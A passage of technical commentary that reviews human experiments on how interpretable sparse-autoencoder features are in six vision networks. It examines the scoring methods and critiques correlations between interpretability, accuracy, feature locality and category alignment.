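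The researchers picked 559 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they selected the three features in each network that contributed most to classifying it. For a given feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a RISE heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature responds. The analysis covered 377 participants who passed the quality checks, 228 of them in the pointing task.

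In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. There is no second photograph to rule out, so elimination does not work. The score compares the click with the new photograph's own RISE heatmap, which participants did not see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a lower value than the heatmap's mean. The score is

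$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean is higher than 70% of the pixels, and someone clicks on a pixel that is higher than 94% of them. The score is

$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.94-0.70}{1-0.70}=0.9.$$

A click on a pixel with exactly the mean value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues define as chance. But random clicks average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This average is 0.40 in this example and 0.35 if the mean is higher than 80% of the pixels. The mean tends to be higher than most pixels when a few bright ones raise it, so random clicks usually score lower on concentrated heatmaps. The true chance level therefore varies between features, though this should work against networks with concentrated features.

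### Describing a feature

In the other task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions on agreement and fit. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model. Fit is how well a description matches small crops around the feature's peak in the nine photographs. The paper calls fit "plausibility", but this is different from the plausibility of a saliency map.

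Because a version of CLIP computes the fit and CLIP is also one of the networks under test, the researchers repeated the scoring with six other programs. The supervised ViT-B always scored higher than the four foundation models, and SigLIP always came last. CLIP ranked third of the six networks in the original scoring but fifth with a program called BLIP.

The ImageNet accuracies in the table come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same pointing data. The second pointing column shows how the same clicks score against heatmaps from HSIC, a different attribution method.

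| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, HSIC | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2% | .803 | .692 | .274 | .493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | .860 | .738 | .273 | .519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | .710 | .649 | .259 | .433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | .796 | .724 | .260 | .458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 78.2% | .797 | .722 | .266 | .440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | .714 | .578 | .253 | .443 | 3.38 |

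Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. The evidence is consistent, but ViT-B is the study's only supervised network of that size. The smaller ViT-S scored almost the same as DINOv3 and CLIP on pointing, and scored lower than both when the correct answers came from HSIC. The researchers also selected features by their contribution to ImageNet classification, which may favour networks that learned from class labels.

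People rated their confidence highest for DINOv2's features, but these features scored lowest for pointing and agreement and second lowest for fit. Someone who compares networks by how well people feel they understand them could therefore pick one of the hardest to understand.

### How much six networks can show about accuracy

The next table gives the correlations between people's scores and three measures of network performance. Segmentation means labelling every part of an image, and grouping means deciding which patches belong to the same object.

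| Measure of the network | Pointing | Fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −.48 | −.60 | −.48 |
| Segmentation | −.54 | −.77 | −.69 |
| Grouping | .12 | .09 | −.12 |

None of these correlations is significant (for ImageNet accuracy and pointing, p = .33). Colin and colleagues conclude that task performance and interpretability are largely independent, but with only six networks, the lack of significance is weak evidence for this.

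The paper also calls these coefficients Spearman's ρ, although they appear to be Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The short paper labels the same −.48 as $r$, the usual symbol for a Pearson correlation, and a Pearson correlation computed from the published scores gives the same value. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing is stronger, at −0.75; it is −0.72 for fit and −0.41 for agreement.

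Even a correlation of −0.75 is not statistically significant with six networks. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in either direction. Six networks can be ordered in 720 ways. If all were equally likely, a rank correlation at least that strong would occur in 24 of them, or 3.3%. Including the next possible value, 0.83, would raise the share to 5.8%. For a Pearson correlation, the usual threshold is about 0.81.

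The correlation of −.48 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −.93 to .54, so more accurate networks could have features that are much harder to understand, or somewhat easier. "Uncorrelated" here means only that the study did not detect a relationship.

All six estimates for classification and segmentation are negative, but they come from the same six networks, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence that more capable networks are harder to understand.

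The correlation also depends on the answer key. With HSIC in place of RISE, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing weakens from −0.75 to −0.23, and the Pearson correlation from −0.48 to −0.15. Colin and colleagues show that the networks rank similarly under the two answer keys (ρ = 0.71), with ViT-B first under both. This agreement is stronger evidence for ViT-B's lead than for any particular relationship with accuracy.

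### Concentrated features were easier to understand

People understood features better in networks whose features responded in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this concentration, which they call locality, with the Hoyer score of each heatmap:

$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their values, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A four-pixel heatmap scores 0 if its pixels are equal, 1 if all its value is in a single pixel, and 0.74 if its values are 3, 1, 0 and 0.

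The correlation with concentration was .91 for pointing (p = .011), .99 for fit and .82 for agreement. The paper also labels these as Spearman's ρ, but with six networks and no ties, ρ cannot be .91 or .99.

A possible explanation is that a small highlight gives people something specific to recognise, such as an ear or a wheel, while a broad one makes them guess what the whole area has in common. The results for DINOv3 fit this explanation. Its training encourages local features, and people pointed to its features much more accurately than to DINOv2's, although the two networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

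Some of the correlation could come from the scoring. In a broad, nearly flat heatmap, small differences determine which pixels rank highest, so even someone who understands the feature perfectly may click in the wrong place. Fit could have a similar problem because it uses crops around the peak, but scoring with whole photographs gave almost the same results. The correlation was weakest for Agreement, which does not use the heatmaps in its scoring, and was only just significant (p = .048).

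Concentration also did not help explain differences between units in the 2023 experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected units with a clear local peak of activation to be easier to understand, but within individual convolutional networks, the rank correlations between local contrast and people's accuracy were only between −0.24 and 0.14. The two studies used different networks, features, tasks and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, the 2023 results give little reason to expect the more concentrated of two features in the same network to be easier to understand.

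### Broad categories mattered more than shared regions

The other property that correlated with people's understanding of a network's features was the network's agreement with people about broad categories. Researchers measure this by showing three objects and asking which is the odd one out. On THINGS, a collection of such judgements, the networks' choices matched people's 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The table compares this property with two others.

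| Property of the network | Pointing | Fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about broad categories (THINGS) | .84 | .85 | .85 |
| Agreement about fine visual similarity (NIGHTS) | −.41 | −.47 | −.33 |
| Overlap with regions people attend to | .14 | .21 | .30 |

Only the correlations for broad categories were significant. Colin and colleagues suggest that people understand a feature more easily if it groups things the way they do. A feature that responds to many kinds of vehicle is easier to name than one that responds to buses and certain buildings.

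This evidence is weaker than the evidence for concentration. A second set of judgements about broad categories gave correlations of 0.71, 0.60 and 0.60, none significant. For pointing, the rank correlation with THINGS is 0.77, below the 0.89 needed for significance with six networks. With HSIC as the reference, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.77, just below the threshold for significance.

The low correlation for overlap matters when judging networks by how plausible their maps look, because a network can use the same region as a person without using the same feature. However, a sample of six networks is too small to rule out a moderate relationship for either overlap or accuracy.

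With so few networks, unrelated properties can also appear to matter. Colin and colleagues report how accurately each autoencoder reconstructed its network's activations. The correlation between this accuracy and pointing, calculated from their tables, is −.76, which is stronger than the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing. They note that this is the opposite of what one would expect if poor reconstruction made features hard to understand. An autoencoder that leaves more out may keep mainly the clearest patterns, or the correlation may be a coincidence.

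In the paper and its appendix, the researchers report 33 correlations, each between a property of the networks and one of the three human scores. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about .0015, and only the correlation between concentration and fit (p < .001) meets that standard.

### Automatic scores disagree about the same networks

Comparing more networks would be much easier if a program could judge whether their features make sense to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested several automated scores for this on features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder and three sets of photographs.

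One of the scores resembles the tasks given to people. A language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature responds to, and predicts the feature's response to other patches. Another, the monosemanticity score, measures how closely the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

A researcher could call the ViT the easiest or the hardest of the three networks to understand, depending on which of the two scores they used. The ViT had the highest monosemanticity score in all nine comparisons. But with two of the three kinds of autoencoder, including the kind that Colin and colleagues used, it came last on the prediction test in all six comparisons.

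Chiaburu and colleagues checked the prediction test against 16 people, but only on two features. The language model's results correlated with the participants' at .62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval .13 to .87). This is some evidence that the test reflects what people understand, but not enough to rank networks by it.

### From a feature to a decision

People may understand each of a network's features and still struggle to interpret its saliency maps, because a saliency map explains a class score, to which many features contribute. Suppose a network recognises a bus by its wheels, its windows and the road. Each feature may be clear when people see it in separate photographs, but a saliency map combines all three in one highlight, so people can't tell which features the network used or how much each one mattered.

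Several features that are hard to understand could also produce a neat saliency map if they all respond to the same animal, so the finding about concentration may not carry over to saliency maps.

The tasks also differ, because people in the pointing task predict a heatmap rather than the network's output. Someone who can find a "wheel" feature in any photograph may be unable to predict whether the network will answer "bus" or "truck". Every participant also saw the heatmaps together with example photographs and a synthetic image, so the experiment does not show how much the heatmaps alone helped.

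The lessons about measurement still apply. Any test that asks people to choose between two answers needs a control group that sees uninformative explanations, because the wrong answer may be easier to rule out for some networks or images than for others. The caption experiment showed that confidence is a poor measure of understanding for saliency maps too.

Researchers could test this directly by computing saliency maps for many networks with one attribution method and asking people to predict each network's answers, as in the husky and fox experiments. Six networks would again be too few, because detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 29. With 38 participants per network, as in the pointing task, the study would need about 1,100 people. Paying each of them $2.95, as Colin and colleagues did, would cost about $3,250.
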